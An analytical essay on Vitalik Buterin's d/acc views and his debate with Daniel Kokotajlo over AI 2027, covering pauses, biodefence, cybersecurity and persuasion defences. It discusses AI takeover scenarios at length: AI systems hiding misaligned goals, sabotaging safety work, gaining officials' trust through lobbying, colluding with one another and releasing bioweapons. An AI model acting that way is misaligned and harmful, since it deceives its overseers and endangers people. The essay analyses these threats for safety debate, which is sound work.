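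Guillaume Verdon objects to control over AI in principle. The title of Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) refers to a "Second Amendment for AI", which compares access to AI with the American right to own guns. On that view, a machine that needs weekly permission to run does not fully belong to its owner. Buterin's exemption for consumer hardware answers this objection for individuals, but not for a start-up that rents a few hundred industrial chips.

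Verdon and Buterin debated whether to slow AI down in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which first aired on 25 March 2026. According to Coinlive, Buterin said he did not oppose AGI but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He argued that more computing power cannot speed up the work of involving people and respecting their circumstances. Some people were building advanced technology while others in the same city were homeless, which he called an extremely imbalanced kind of acceleration.

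MEXC summarizes Verdon's view as being that broad acceleration is the best protection against monopoly. That view is partly right about the soft pause. The switch would give three organisations enormous power, which is awkward for a programme meant to spread power out. But they could use their signatures only to stop the hardware for everyone, not to reserve AI for themselves as a company with a monopoly could. The monopoly risk during a pause comes mainly from whoever still has machines without the component. Verdon's objection is therefore strongest if many such machines exist, and in that case the pause would not work well anyway.

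### Slowing the build-out instead

By late 2026, Buterin was also willing to support a milder restraint without waiting for an emergency. On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 28 of which proposed to limit building. Five days later, Buterin wrote on X that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good" (Frances, 2026, *Crypto Bubble Check*). He said he could make the case without any "doomer arguments".

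He reasoned that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. That fits Epoch's estimate fairly well, which implies that better algorithms would make up for a fourfold difference in computing power in 16 months. People could use the extra time to protect themselves against cyberattacks and biological risks. He also thought science would lose much less than a year for each year AI slowed down, because many other things hold research back.

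If today's data centres can catch up within two years, limiting new ones delays dangerous AI by no more than two years, so the same estimate limits both the policy's harm and its benefit. Unlike the soft pause, limiting new data centres leaves existing machines running, so researchers could still use AI to build defences. It also needs no new component or international body. But a local ban does not meet Buterin's January 2025 aim of limiting everyone equally, because a company can build its data centre in another state or country.

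## Could defensive technology protect people from a superhuman AI, as the response to AI 2027 argued?

Buterin regarded liability and the soft pause as ways to gain time, which people would then use to build defences. In January 2025, Buterin connected those defences to AI by asking how an AI would go about taking over the world. He thought of three routes and matched each to a field of d/acc:

- hacking into people's computers, which calls for cyber defence
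- releasing an extremely dangerous plague, which calls for biological defence
- persuading people to trust it, or to distrust each other, which calls for information defence

In 2023 he had admitted that none of his four fields dealt with superintelligent AI, so the list was an advance. But it did not explain how the defences would withstand an opponent far more intelligent than the people using them. He addressed that question in July 2025, in "My response to AI 2027".

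### How humanity loses in AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagine an American company called OpenBrain that uses its AI systems to build better ones. Its competitors are three to nine months behind, and one of them is a Chinese company called DeepCent. The story has two endings, and Buterin mostly discusses the one in which everybody dies:

1. In 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The training rewards success at tasks and cannot tell honest claims from claims that merely look honest, so Agent-4 ends up with goals of its own and hides them.
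2. The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work, and somebody leaks their memo. With DeepCent only two months behind, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the system.
3. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 excels at office politics and lobbying, and within months most senior officials trust its advice.
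4. In 2028, the American and Chinese governments each let their AIs into the military and put them in charge of new factories. By the end of the year, the factories are producing a million robots a month.
5. In 2029, the two countries' AIs, both misaligned, propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed system called Consensus-1 replaces them. It inherits their goals and has no rival.
6. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that people are in its way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

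In AI 2027, the AI has almost finished taking over before it kills anyone. By 2030 it runs the factories, controls the drones and has captured the governments. The scenario suggests that people probably lost their last plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027. Buterin concentrates on the attack itself, and much of the argument that followed is about whether anyone could still resist when the attack came.

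### Giving both sides the same technology

Buterin's response to AI 2027 assumed for the sake of argument that the leading AI would have the abilities the scenario gives it. He set aside the question of whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He also set aside the scenario's dates, though he doubted them, as most critics did. The length of the tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months, and at that rate AI would not do the equivalent of a whole human career until the mid-2030s.

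Buterin objected that everyone else's defences seem to stand still in AI 2027. Even in the ending where everyone dies, people can cure cancer and ageing and upload their minds by 2029. He argued that a civilization with that kind of medicine would have better defences against a plague in 2030 than the world had in 2025. He admitted that many of his proposals would be unrealistic today. But if the strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he thought the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

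In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. He saw no contradiction in the scenario. He imagined that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs would buy up, partner with or crush their competitors. People would get their cures, but nearly all the new technology would come from AIs working together towards misaligned goals. In his account, no independent second-strongest AI would exist to install the filters.

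### Stopping a plague

A disease spreads when each person who catches it passes it on to more than one other person on average. Buterin wanted to reduce this number, called R0 when nobody is immune yet, by combining several measures, none of which has to be perfect. He guessed that filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could divide transmission by four. Instant tests that let infected people know to stay at home could divide it by three, and even a crude boost to the immune system in the nose and lungs could divide it by 1.5. Multiplied together, these would divide transmission by 18, and he put the total effect at perhaps 10 to 20 or more.

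He thought this would be enough to stop every existing airborne disease, including measles. Estimates of R0 for measles usually run from 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would bring R0 to 1 or below, but a tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would still spread. An AI might also design something more contagious than measles.

The weapon in AI 2027 spreads quietly, so people would not know when to stay at home. Without the threefold reduction from staying at home, Buterin's measures cut transmission only by a factor of six, and a disease with an R0 of 15 would still spread from each person to 2.5 others. He therefore relied on machines that continually sequence genetic material in the environment. Unlike a standard PCR test, which finds only sequences that somebody already knows to look for, broader sequencing can detect new ones. He expected this monitoring to catch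 even a combination of pathogens and chemicals that are harmless separately.

Sequencing would make it much harder to infect the whole world unnoticed, but detecting a new virus does not reveal what it will do. If the virus causes no symptoms and becomes deadly only when triggered by a spray nobody has seen yet, people might know about it for months and decide that avoiding it isn't worth staying at home.

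Buterin also considered what technology might allow by 2030 if it advances as fast as it does in the scenario. People might have microscopic filters in their lungs, or wear a device that prints a treatment and injects it as soon as they catch something. They might move their minds into robots, with a backup on Mars. He accepted that none of the biological measures would stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), but he doubted that either could kill everyone as suddenly as the plague does in AI 2027.

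Buterin did not expect people to come through a war with a superhuman AI unharmed. He argued that a high chance of even partial failure would discourage an AI from attacking if it already had a comfortable position to lose. This argument is sensible if the AI must attack now or never, but weaker if it can wait. In AI 2027, Consensus-1 delays its betrayal for an unusually long time to be sure of success, and its robot economy grows faster than the human one in the meantime. Better defences might only make it wait longer, unless people could use the delay to catch up.

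Kokotajlo agreed that a real conflict would probably be messier than his story, which he and his co-authors had kept short and simple. But he thought surviving the first attack would not save anyone for long. If France had a power grid no AI could hack, for example, it would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones from factories in both the United States and China. The commenter Viliam added that an AI preparing for war could keep a list of everybody who used air filters and send drones after them.

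### Three conditions for the defences to work

Buterin recognised that air filters would not help if the AI controlled everything else. He gave three conditions for his defences to protect more than a few hobbyists:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control them all.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone's defences and switch them off at once.
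- Consensus-1 does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thought the first condition might or might not be met. Governments might lazily hand their security to one contractor, such as the American data company Palantir, or they might combine local and open-source technology.

Lukas Finnveden, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, doubted that local police forces could resist a national military, even if each force had its own AI. He thought it more promising to have different companies supply the AI for different military units. Kokotajlo replied that the United States could do this but would not, because it would slow the country down in its race with China. He added that officials in the scenario have already decided that OpenBrain's AIs are safe, and that those AIs, which are superhuman at lobbying, would argue against the change.

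### Securing the computers

Buterin thinks that cybersecurity will favour defenders in the long run, which he admits is more optimistic than the usual expert view. If only one person has a superhuman bug-finding program, they can break into many systems. But if everyone has it, developers will run it on their own code before release, leaving attackers little to exploit. Developers are also getting better at isolating programs from each other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the rest.

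To support this, he used a survey by an AI research tool to chart falling bug rates in software written to the highest security standards. The chart is thin evidence for such a large claim. Even at one serious bug per 100,000 lines, a system with 10 million lines of code has 100 serious bugs, and an attacker may need only one.

Buterin expected some bugs to remain because it is hard to work out what people want a program to do, and others because companies would rather add features to unimportant software than fix its faults. He thought neither kind mattered for "the thing keeping us alive", but the first might. The controls of a power grid have to carry out an engineer's emergency order and reject an impostor's, so somebody has to specify correctly who counts as an engineer and what counts as an emergency.

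Buterin's best argument starts from the scenario's own assumptions. AI 2027 imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as a human. If all of them together cannot write secure code, he argued, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence could break anything but couldn't protect anything. But it doesn't show that the copies would work for the defenders, and in the scenario Agent-4 is in charge of OpenBrain's cybersecurity.

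Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires, might get around this problem. A simple program can check a proof no matter who wrote it, so people could in principle use proofs from an AI they did not trust. The commenter Thane Ruthenis raised a difficulty while discussing tools that a superintelligence might give people to check that it was keeping a bargain. He expected it to exploit bugs in the proof checker or people's tendency to misunderstand what the tools do. Engineers can reduce the first danger by keeping the checker very small. The second is harder to reduce, because even a valid proof does not protect people if it proves the wrong property.

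A proof also depends on its assumptions. Much secure software assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #197* that in December 2026 the US government and several of the largest technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. He warned that AI would break things in ways nobody had considered. Verified code offers little protection if an attacker can break the encryption it relies on.

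Buterin also wanted more trustworthy hardware, since secure software doesn't help on a chip someone has tampered with. He saw the IRIS project, which tries to make chips easier to inspect, as a starting point. He thought manufacturers of critical components would eventually have to design their production lines around verification.

In September 2026, Buterin said he was betting about 90% of his wealth on AI helping defenders more than attackers in cryptocurrency security, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. He had also committed $40 million to biodefence, cybersecurity and secure hardware. But he wrote that the world needed as much time as possible to fix old code and verify new code before the most powerful attacks arrived. His optimism about cybersecurity therefore depends on how quickly people can replace the software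 they already use.

### Resisting persuasion

Buterin proposed two ways to protect people from a superhumanly persuasive AI. The first was many separate online communities instead of a few giant platforms, so that no single campaign could reach everybody. The second was to give each person an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interest. An early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on a user's phone for dangerous links, suspicious cryptocurrency addresses and rumours.

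A person facing a persuasive superhuman AI would then have help from an AI that was only slightly less intelligent. Buterin knew that few people would have such a tool by 2027 but argued that this might not matter. If all the important decisions happen within one election cycle, it would be enough to protect the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make them. Many of those people already consult several AIs.

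Kokotajlo replied that no such helper would exist. In the scenario, people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's AIs might be clever enough to see through Agent-5, but they are misaligned too, and American officials would not trust a Chinese system to advise them about an American one. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn to test an AI's alignment by 2028. To hide their misalignment, the AIs would have to keep people from discovering a test that the AIs might already know. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain an AI that was only somewhat better than humans.

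The apps Buterin had in mind might also miss Agent-5's influence, because they look for lies and scams, and Agent-5 wins trust mainly by giving excellent advice. It lobbies in ordinary ways, trades favours, and plays down arguments for options that would go against its interests. An app that checked every factual claim might find nothing wrong. To detect the influence, it would have to notice which options Agent-5 had failed to recommend, which requires nearly as much understanding of the situation as Agent-5 has. An official with three honest advisers of about equal ability could compare their answers, but a rumour checker would be of little use.

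### Who would build the defences?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thought Buterin had misjudged where the defences would come from. By 2028 in the scenario, the best AIs do nearly all the inventing and are on the same side. They could fail to invent a technology that would block their takeover, or produce a poor version of it. He also thought it a mistake to assess the AI's plan one weapon at a time, because a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people could list.

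Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought this sabotage would be riskier for the AI than Demski assumed. OpenBrain's staff could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and they could retrain it. Davidson doubted that OpenBrain would make this much effort, but he was more optimistic than Kokotajlo.

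Kokotajlo answered by comparing OpenBrain's AIs to OpenAI's leaders. If the leaders really wanted to avoid concentrating power, he argued, they would be spending heavily on better ways of governing their company. They were not, yet the public had not concluded that they were acting in bad faith, because people disagree about what the company should do. He thought the AIs could hide their bad faith in the same way, by funding many impressive d/acc projects but not the ones that would stop them.

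Finnveden pointed out a weakness in the analogy. A few non-profits have little influence over OpenAI, but the government and most of civil society acting together would have a great deal. He thought a company's influence over AIs running on its own computers was closer to the second case. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true of a company whose staff were united behind d/acc and distrusted their AI. In his scenario, though, the leadership trusts Agent-5 and only a few junior employees are afraid of it.

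Davidson's test is therefore most useful early, before the company trusts its AI with most of its work and while experts can still recognise a good idea. This supports Buterin's wider case for starting work on defences before superintelligence arrives, while people can still build and check them themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that people would start building defences early. He had not read Buterin's essay when he commented, but repeated a question he had put to anyone who expects defensive AI to stay ahead. Some people had developed psychosis after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even Covid had not led governments to end the laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily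 in defence.

These examples are evidence of what people have chosen to do, and Buterin's technical arguments do not address those choices. He would have to answer that people can choose differently, and he had built d/acc around persuading them to. But the plan requires them to change faster than usual, in response to a danger that many of them do not believe in.

### Would the other AIs help people or each other?

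Several powerful AIs could check one another if some of them had a reason to side with people. Finnveden feared that none would. If all of them were misaligned, they could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won, much as the American and Chinese AIs do in the AI 2027 scenario. Demski added that even if hundreds of companies built AIs, they would train them with similar methods and data, so the AIs might share the same faults.

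Davidson asked why the AIs would make a deal with each other rather than with humans. Any one of them could expose the rest. People can offer contracts that courts enforce, while an AI plotting to break the law gives its partners good reason to doubt its promises. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that three AIs might expect a third of the universe each if they won together, while one that helped people defeat the other two might ask for 80%.

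Finnveden favoured trying to make such deals but did not expect them to be reliable. He thought people were less than 50% likely to prevent a takeover by credibly offering AIs a large share of all future resources, even if they could. Beyond a certain level of AI ability, people might also be unable to tell which AI was telling the truth about the others. Ruthenis was more pessimistic, arguing that a superintelligence would betray its human partners once it no longer needed them.

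Davidson replied that some AIs might settle for much less, since the first large sum of money may be worth far more to them than the second. He eventually accepted that superintelligent AIs would be competent enough to reach useful agreements with each other, and that people might well not be. So the threat of exposure probably protects people best while AIs are only moderately superhuman, when a plot is still risky for them and a human expert can still follow the evidence one AI offers against another.

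In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) puts more trust in AIs that check one another. Naam, a technologist and novelist, considers concentrated power the greatest risk and wants the whole field to use each developer's AIs to examine the others'. But he says he would reconsider if he believed that one AI model alone could pose a material risk of extinction, which is the kind of model AI 2027 describes. Buterin's case is more ambitious, because he grants such a model for the sake of argument and still prefers a world with many AIs.

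### How far ahead is the leader?

Most of these disagreements come down to how far the strongest AI is ahead of its rivals, and whether any strong AI is trustworthy.

| | A rival is close behind | The leader is far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one strong AI is trustworthy** | It can build and run the defences that Buterin describes | People are safe only if the trustworthy AI is the leader and remains trustworthy |
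| **No strong AI is trustworthy** | The AIs may collude, or one may expose the others | The leader can sabotage the defences, as Demski fears |

Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was rapidly improving itself, and if at least one of them had an aligned AI. He thought this unlikely because of the "alignment tax", the extra time and effort it takes to make an AI safe. He expected it to put a careful company more than three months behind, so the company with a trustworthy AI would tend to be too far back to help.

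Davidson thought that six months might be close enough, because factories and robots take years to build. The scenario's dates partly support this. Agent-5 appears in November 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030, so a company six months behind would have a similar system by May 2028 and about two years to use it before the attack.

But six months is also a very long time for the AIs. By mid-2028 in the story, the Agent-5 collective has done a century's worth of thinking in half a year. An AI that far ahead might use its lead to keep a rival from reaching the same level, for example by persuading the government to merge the companies. A six-month lead could easily determine who gets to compete, even if Davidson is probably right that it would not determine who can build more air filters.

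Some evidence on the size of the lead was available by 2026. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus judged it largely on a par with the best American models, which would suggest a very small lead (Marcus, in *China has all but caught up*). In hacking, however, the gap was large. British and American government institutes tested the model on ExploitBench, a measure of offensive cyber ability, and iProUP reports that it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading closed American models. iProUP also reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the model's offensive abilities, which may explain part of the gap.

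Buterin's argument depends on a rival being close in the abilities that matter for defence, and general benchmarks can miss a large gap in one of them. The figures also predate any AI that could do what Agent-4 does. A small gap between companies that rely mainly on human researchers could grow quickly once one of them automates its research.

### What Buterin concluded

Buterin called his arguments speculative and warned against acting as if they were nearly certain. He still supported much of the usual AI safety programme, including alignment work, except where it makes AI more capable, and rules that make AI companies more transparent. He also still wanted to slow the development of superintelligence, because he thought it would be less risky in ten years than in three, and even less risky in thirty. Kokotajlo agreed that more time would leave more room for defences.

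Buterin thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware was probably the least intrusive way to slow the development of superhuman AI. He noted that much of the technology for securing chips would also help inspectors verify compliance, and he insisted that the treaty should not exempt armies.

Buterin argued that defence is hopeless mainly when one group gets far ahead of everybody else, so spreading the technology could make people safer. Many people in AI safety disagree with him about who should have powerful AI. Opponents of open models often assume that defence is hopeless and that the only good outcome is for well-meaning people to reach superintelligence first. Buterin did not think his argument justified advancing the frontier faster just because the results were open. Kokotajlo agreed that hostility to open source becomes riskier if these arguments are right.

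Others were less sure. The commenter Yonathan Arbel pointed out that users often strip the safeguards from open models, and that the next breakthrough might need very little computing power. Mowshowitz thought in December 2026 that some new AI abilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. A lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get the same tools, but only if the leader shares what it finds, and a lead doesn't protect anyone from the leading AI itself.

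Buterin also wanted defences to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. In other words, people should make themselves harder to harm instead of building a central authority that watches everyone for threats. He argued that a powerful AI could take over such an authority and turn it against the public. AI 2027 illustrates this danger, since Agent-5 largely designed the monitoring system that OpenBrain uses to watch it.

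Kokotajlo thought Buterin's conclusion about defensive technology might be the only one he rejected. He also favoured defences where they work, but argued that people deal with murder by catching murderers because giving everybody body armour isn't feasible. He put superintelligence in the same class, and thought misalignment may be tolerable in weaker AIs but not in the most powerful ones. The two positions are compatible for a threat like disease, where defences are fairly cheap and useful anyway. They conflict over a robot army, because nobody has proposed a defence that would let an ordinary town survive one.

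Buterin and Kokotajlo both opposed relying on a single dominant AI. In the happier ending of AI 2027, the United States slows down in time to make its AI's reasoning understandable to humans. Buterin observed that people would then depend on one superintelligent mind staying aligned, with no obvious way out and nothing to fall back on if it failed. Kokotajlo wanted countries to regulate advanced AI together. He said this arrangement would be a "hegemon" only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Another commenter, Noah Weinberger, replied that five countries can veto anything the Council does, so a binding treaty was a long way off.

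Davidson concluded from Buterin's view that if a trustworthy AI can be useful without being the strongest, the world is better off when even one company solves alignment. Governments would then also have a reason not to merge all the companies into one project.

Buterin made a similar case in late 2026 against "Plan C", his name for a strategy in which safety-minded companies race ahead of less trusted ones, press for a worldwide halt and share the benefits afterwards. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, he argued that if several companies adopted the plan, they would start to see one another as threats and end up racing each other. He suggested splitting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, between different countries so that no single organization had all of them. This would make it harder for one company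 to seize control, but it would not make the model more trustworthy.

### The scenario Kokotajlo asked for

Kokotajlo ended his reply by challenging Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027, with a page on the defences people could start building now, a page on where events begin to differ from the original, and up to three pages on what happens until about 2035. In Buterin's scenario, misaligned AIs would have to win the trust of company and political leaders and still fail to take over, unless he could explain why the leaders would not trust them. Kokotajlo predicted that writing it would expose the difficulties. For example, nobody would be able to build an AI that resists Consensus-1's persuasion until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AIs might already be undermining whoever tried.

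Buterin did not reply in the discussion and does not appear to have written the scenario. Shanzson responded to the challenge with a "Vitalik-inspired" version in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, but that is another writer's view of how events might go. The lack of a scenario from Buterin matters because each of his defences is plausible separately, while Kokotajlo's objection is about the order of events. Anyone writing a dated scenario would have to specify who installs the filters, who pays for them, and why an AI that advises the government lets it happen.

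Kokotajlo told readers of Buterin's response that he did not expect events to move quite as fast as *AI 2027* describes either, and that he regretted not listening to a colleague who had wanted to call it "AI 2028". A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year at publication, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The team still did not place the danger far in the future. *Plan A*, their policy story of July 2026, starts from a similar timeline and has the world heading for an intelligence explosion in the late 2020s. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, credits it on Astral Codex Ten with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026.

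On 11 July 2026, a year after his response, Buterin returned to the question of speed in a post on X. According to *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026), a report by RT en Español, the Spanish service of the Russian state broadcaster, he described one camp that expects superintelligence before 2040 and another that sees AI as a normal stage in the development of technology. He was not sure which was right. He remained open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, and favoured defences useful either way, such as cryptography and formally verified software.

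He also proposed that the two camps agree in advance on indicators of serious danger, such as a severe economic crisis or a large-scale security threat. These would help settle the argument if AI causes visible damage before it becomes superhuman, but they would help much less in a world like the one in AI 2027. In that scenario, an indicator of security threats would probably have been triggered in 2028 and 2029, when the United States and China were racing to build new weapons. But the AIs then proposed the deal that ended the arms race. By the end of 2029, most diseases had cures, poverty had ended and the world was unusually stable, so anyone watching the indicators in the last months before the attack would probably have concluded that the danger had passed.

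## Did the main worry move from misaligned AI to people misusing it?

Buterin's focus shifted from rogue AI to people in January 2025, then returned to rogue AI in July. In 2023, he described an AI that might replace humans as the apex species, but he also wrote about his fear of people misusing AI. His January 2025 essay discussed users, companies and armies, and much of it was about which of them a court could punish. His July 2025 essay was almost entirely about a rogue AI.

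| Text | Who does the harm | By what means | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My techno-optimism", November 2023 | A superintelligent AI; governments and small elites | Extinction or permanent loss of control; surveillance and automated war | Defensive technology, AI built as a tool, power spread widely |
| 80,000 Hours interview, 2024 | An AI that nobody controls; an organisation with all the power | Extinction; a world government that nobody can escape | Persuading developers to build tools and defences |
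| "d/acc: one year later", January 2025 | Armed forces above all; careless users and companies; AI acting by itself | A superintelligence disaster; hacking, plague and manipulation | Liability, with the soft pause as a fallback; defences |
| "My response to AI 2027", July 2025 | A misaligned AI | Hacking, plague and persuasion | Defences in many hands; slower development |
| Post on superintelligence, August 2025 | Armed forces and others exempt from safety rules; a single superintelligent AI | Ignoring the rules; acting on its own will with no rival to check it | Many AI systems, supported by new laws and incentives |
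| Later statements, December 2025 to November 2026 | AIs; other people, including companies that mean well | Loss of human freedom and power; a closed race to superintelligence | A way to cut computing power; a slower build-out; wider access to AI and defences |

### Surveillance and dictatorship in 2023

The 2023 essay has a section called "The sky is near, the emperor is everywhere". The title reverses a Chinese saying about how little a distant ruler can do to people in the provinces. Buterin described governments that let a protest go ahead, then use surveillance to identify participants and quietly go after them later. He also feared that AI would let a tiny group run a country. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and similar technology might let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a population.

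War was part of the same worry. Buterin quoted a writer who argued that rulers have always needed at least an excuse for a war, because they had to persuade people to fight it. A ruler with an automated army could go to war without one. Such an army could also help a ruler stay in power, since machines would not desert or refuse to fire on a crowd. Such a dictatorship could last much longer than earlier ones, which depended on the loyalty of many people.

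Buterin thought the two dangers were connected, because people frightened of a rogue AI may create a dictator to protect them from it. He told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that putting all the power into one strong organisation would create "the most powerful Big Brother from which there is no escape".

In January 2025, Buterin discussed enthusiasts for decentralized AI who take only one of these fears seriously, the fear of dictatorship. They want to spread AI as widely as possible but pay little attention to defence. He thought this might prevent a dictatorship, but would leave everyone exposed to disasters and do too little to stop humanity from losing power to AI. It might not prevent a dictatorship for long either, because where attack is easy, somebody can offer protection and then stay in charge.

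Other people want safety and will accept central control to get it. Buterin's extreme example was a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which everyone wears a tag that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret in real time. Buterin objected that the central authority often becomes the source of the danger. He cited Covid, which may have come from government-funded research, and complained that the World Health Organization took years to accept that the virus was airborne. The origin of Covid is still disputed, so the first point depends on the theory that the virus came from a laboratory, though the complaint about the World Health Organization does not.

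### Why armed forces?

By January 2025 his fear of governments had become more specific. Buterin judged that armed forces were the most likely source of a superintelligence catastrophe, for three reasons:

- Their record with biological research over half a century and more shows that they are willing to do terrible things and that they make mistakes.
- They were adopting AI quickly, as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza showed.
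- Safety laws would probably exempt them and their contractors.

A 1979 Soviet accident illustrates the first reason. A military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty against biological weapons but was making them anyway, and it blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Outside inspectors might have prevented the deaths, but they could not get in.

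An army could cause a superintelligence catastrophe in two ways. It could misuse an obedient AI to seize power or destroy an enemy, or it could hurry to build an AI that turns out to be misaligned and lose control of it, in which case the army would be to blame for building it. Buterin's point about terrible intentions supports the fear of misuse, and his point about mistakes supports the fear of losing control. So his judgement about armies is mainly about who would be reckless enough to let misalignment happen, and doesn't mean that he had stopped worrying about it.

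Public evidence since then only weakly supports the claim about armies. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to a company, OpenAI, and were taking part in a test. But armies keep their accidents secret, so the lack of a known military case is weak evidence that none has happened. Companies also build most of the leading systems and sell them to governments, so the exemption may matter most where a company removes or relaxes its usual safeguards for a military customer.

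### The August 2025 post

ForkLog reported an August 2025 exchange on X in which a 3D artist who posts as Utah teapot called AI alignment a fictitious job, arguing that nobody can say which human values an AI should follow and that people's values aren't coherent. Buterin answered that plenty of things are clearly wrong, such as killing or imprisoning innocent people. He thought researchers were not yet good enough at alignment to make sure a single superintelligent AI would avoid even those.

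This is a good reply to the artist because people who disagree about what a good life is can still agree that a machine should not kill them. Alignment researchers can work on preventing that without a complete theory of human values. The reply is also pessimistic, since Buterin doubted that researchers could achieve even this minimum.

Utah teapot then complained that the alignment field was helping restrict public access to AI while large companies sold their systems for use in war. The artist cited Anthropic, which makes separate versions of its models for governments. Buterin shared many of these concerns. He said the greatest risks would come from armed forces and other powerful bodies that can exempt themselves from the rules.

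This statement is the strongest evidence that his main worry may have moved to people. But in the same exchange he said that a catastrophe becomes more likely if there is only one superintelligent agent with a will of its own. He wanted many AI systems, so that none could control everything. He did not expect the market to produce this on its own, and thought it would take changes to laws and incentives that large corporations might dislike.

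Having many AI systems could help against both dangers. Rival AIs might limit what a rogue one can do, and separate owners would make it harder for one of them to rule everybody. It helps less against armies. If ten governments exempt their armed forces from the rules, ten powerful AIs will be unregulated, and each army will have a reason to hurry because of the other nine.

### How the occasion shaped each text

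Buterin often wrote in reply to someone and had to address the danger that person had raised. *AI 2027* is about a misaligned AI, so his response had to be too. In the August post, he was replying to an artist worried about companies and governments. These differences in emphasis are therefore weak evidence of what he feared most when he wrote each one.

The January 2025 essay needs a more careful reading, because Buterin chose its subject himself. He was looking for regulation he could support, and chose liability. A liability rule needs a defendant, and nobody could expect to collect damages from a rogue AI. That part of the essay focuses on people largely because he chose liability as the remedy.

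Liability rules were also meant to prevent a rogue AI. Buterin hoped that users who could be sued for the harm their AI did would choose tools that extend the human mind, which he called "mecha suits," over self-sustaining AI. That would make misaligned AI less attractive to build.

Buterin admitted that armies cannot be held liable, so his judgement about armed forces made his own proposal look weaker. He included it anyway and repeated it seven months later, so the occasion does not explain it. This is reasonable evidence that his emphasis shifted from governments that spy on their citizens to armies that build dangerous AI, but not that he had become less afraid of misalignment. In July 2025 he still wanted to slow down superintelligence, which would make little sense if he expected it to follow instructions.

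### The probabilities he has given

Buterin's stated probabilities of catastrophe can't settle the matter. They fell only slightly, from about 10% in 2023 to 8 or 9% in 2024.

Buterin had lowered the figure partly because progress in AI seemed to have slowed. He told 80,000 Hours that this might be because the big jump had come from the one-time discovery that it was worth spending a billion dollars on training instead of a hundred. Wiblin doubted this, since GPT-4 had cost about $100 million and large technology companies could afford far more. Buterin also saw signs that companies were taking more care, though he wasn't convinced that this explained the slowdown. He was encouraged that the public had heard of the danger.

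None of these reasons is about whether people would misuse AI. The estimate also combines every terrible outcome. An estimate of 9% could be 7% for a rogue AI and 2% for a human tyrant, or the reverse, and a fall from 10% to 8% would look the same in either case. To show that his worry had moved, he would have to give separate figures for the two risks at two different times.

By late 2026, Buterin's main reason for lowering the estimate no longer held. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) described AI as progressing rapidly, from the chatbots of 2024 to systems that do research mathematics. He said he had only medium confidence in his views about where things were heading, and that anyone with more was "totally crazy".

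In the same post he returned to the divide between people who expect superintelligence soon and people who don't. Those who expect only another industrial revolution have no particular reason to fear a rogue superintelligence, but strong reason to object if a few people in one country decide who gets to use the technology. He compared such control to sorting the world's population into second class, first class and business class.

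A rogue superintelligence is a danger only if somebody can build one, but a few companies could gain far too much power with AI that is merely very useful. Buterin is unsure about the future, so he can worry about concentrated power with more confidence, even if he thinks extinction would be worse. This may be why he writes more about people and institutions in his later work.

### Air filters

If the same defences worked against both misaligned AI and people misusing AI, it would matter less which danger was greater. Clean indoor air is the best example of such a defence, because a filter removes a virus from the air whether the virus came from an animal, a terrorist, an army or an AI.

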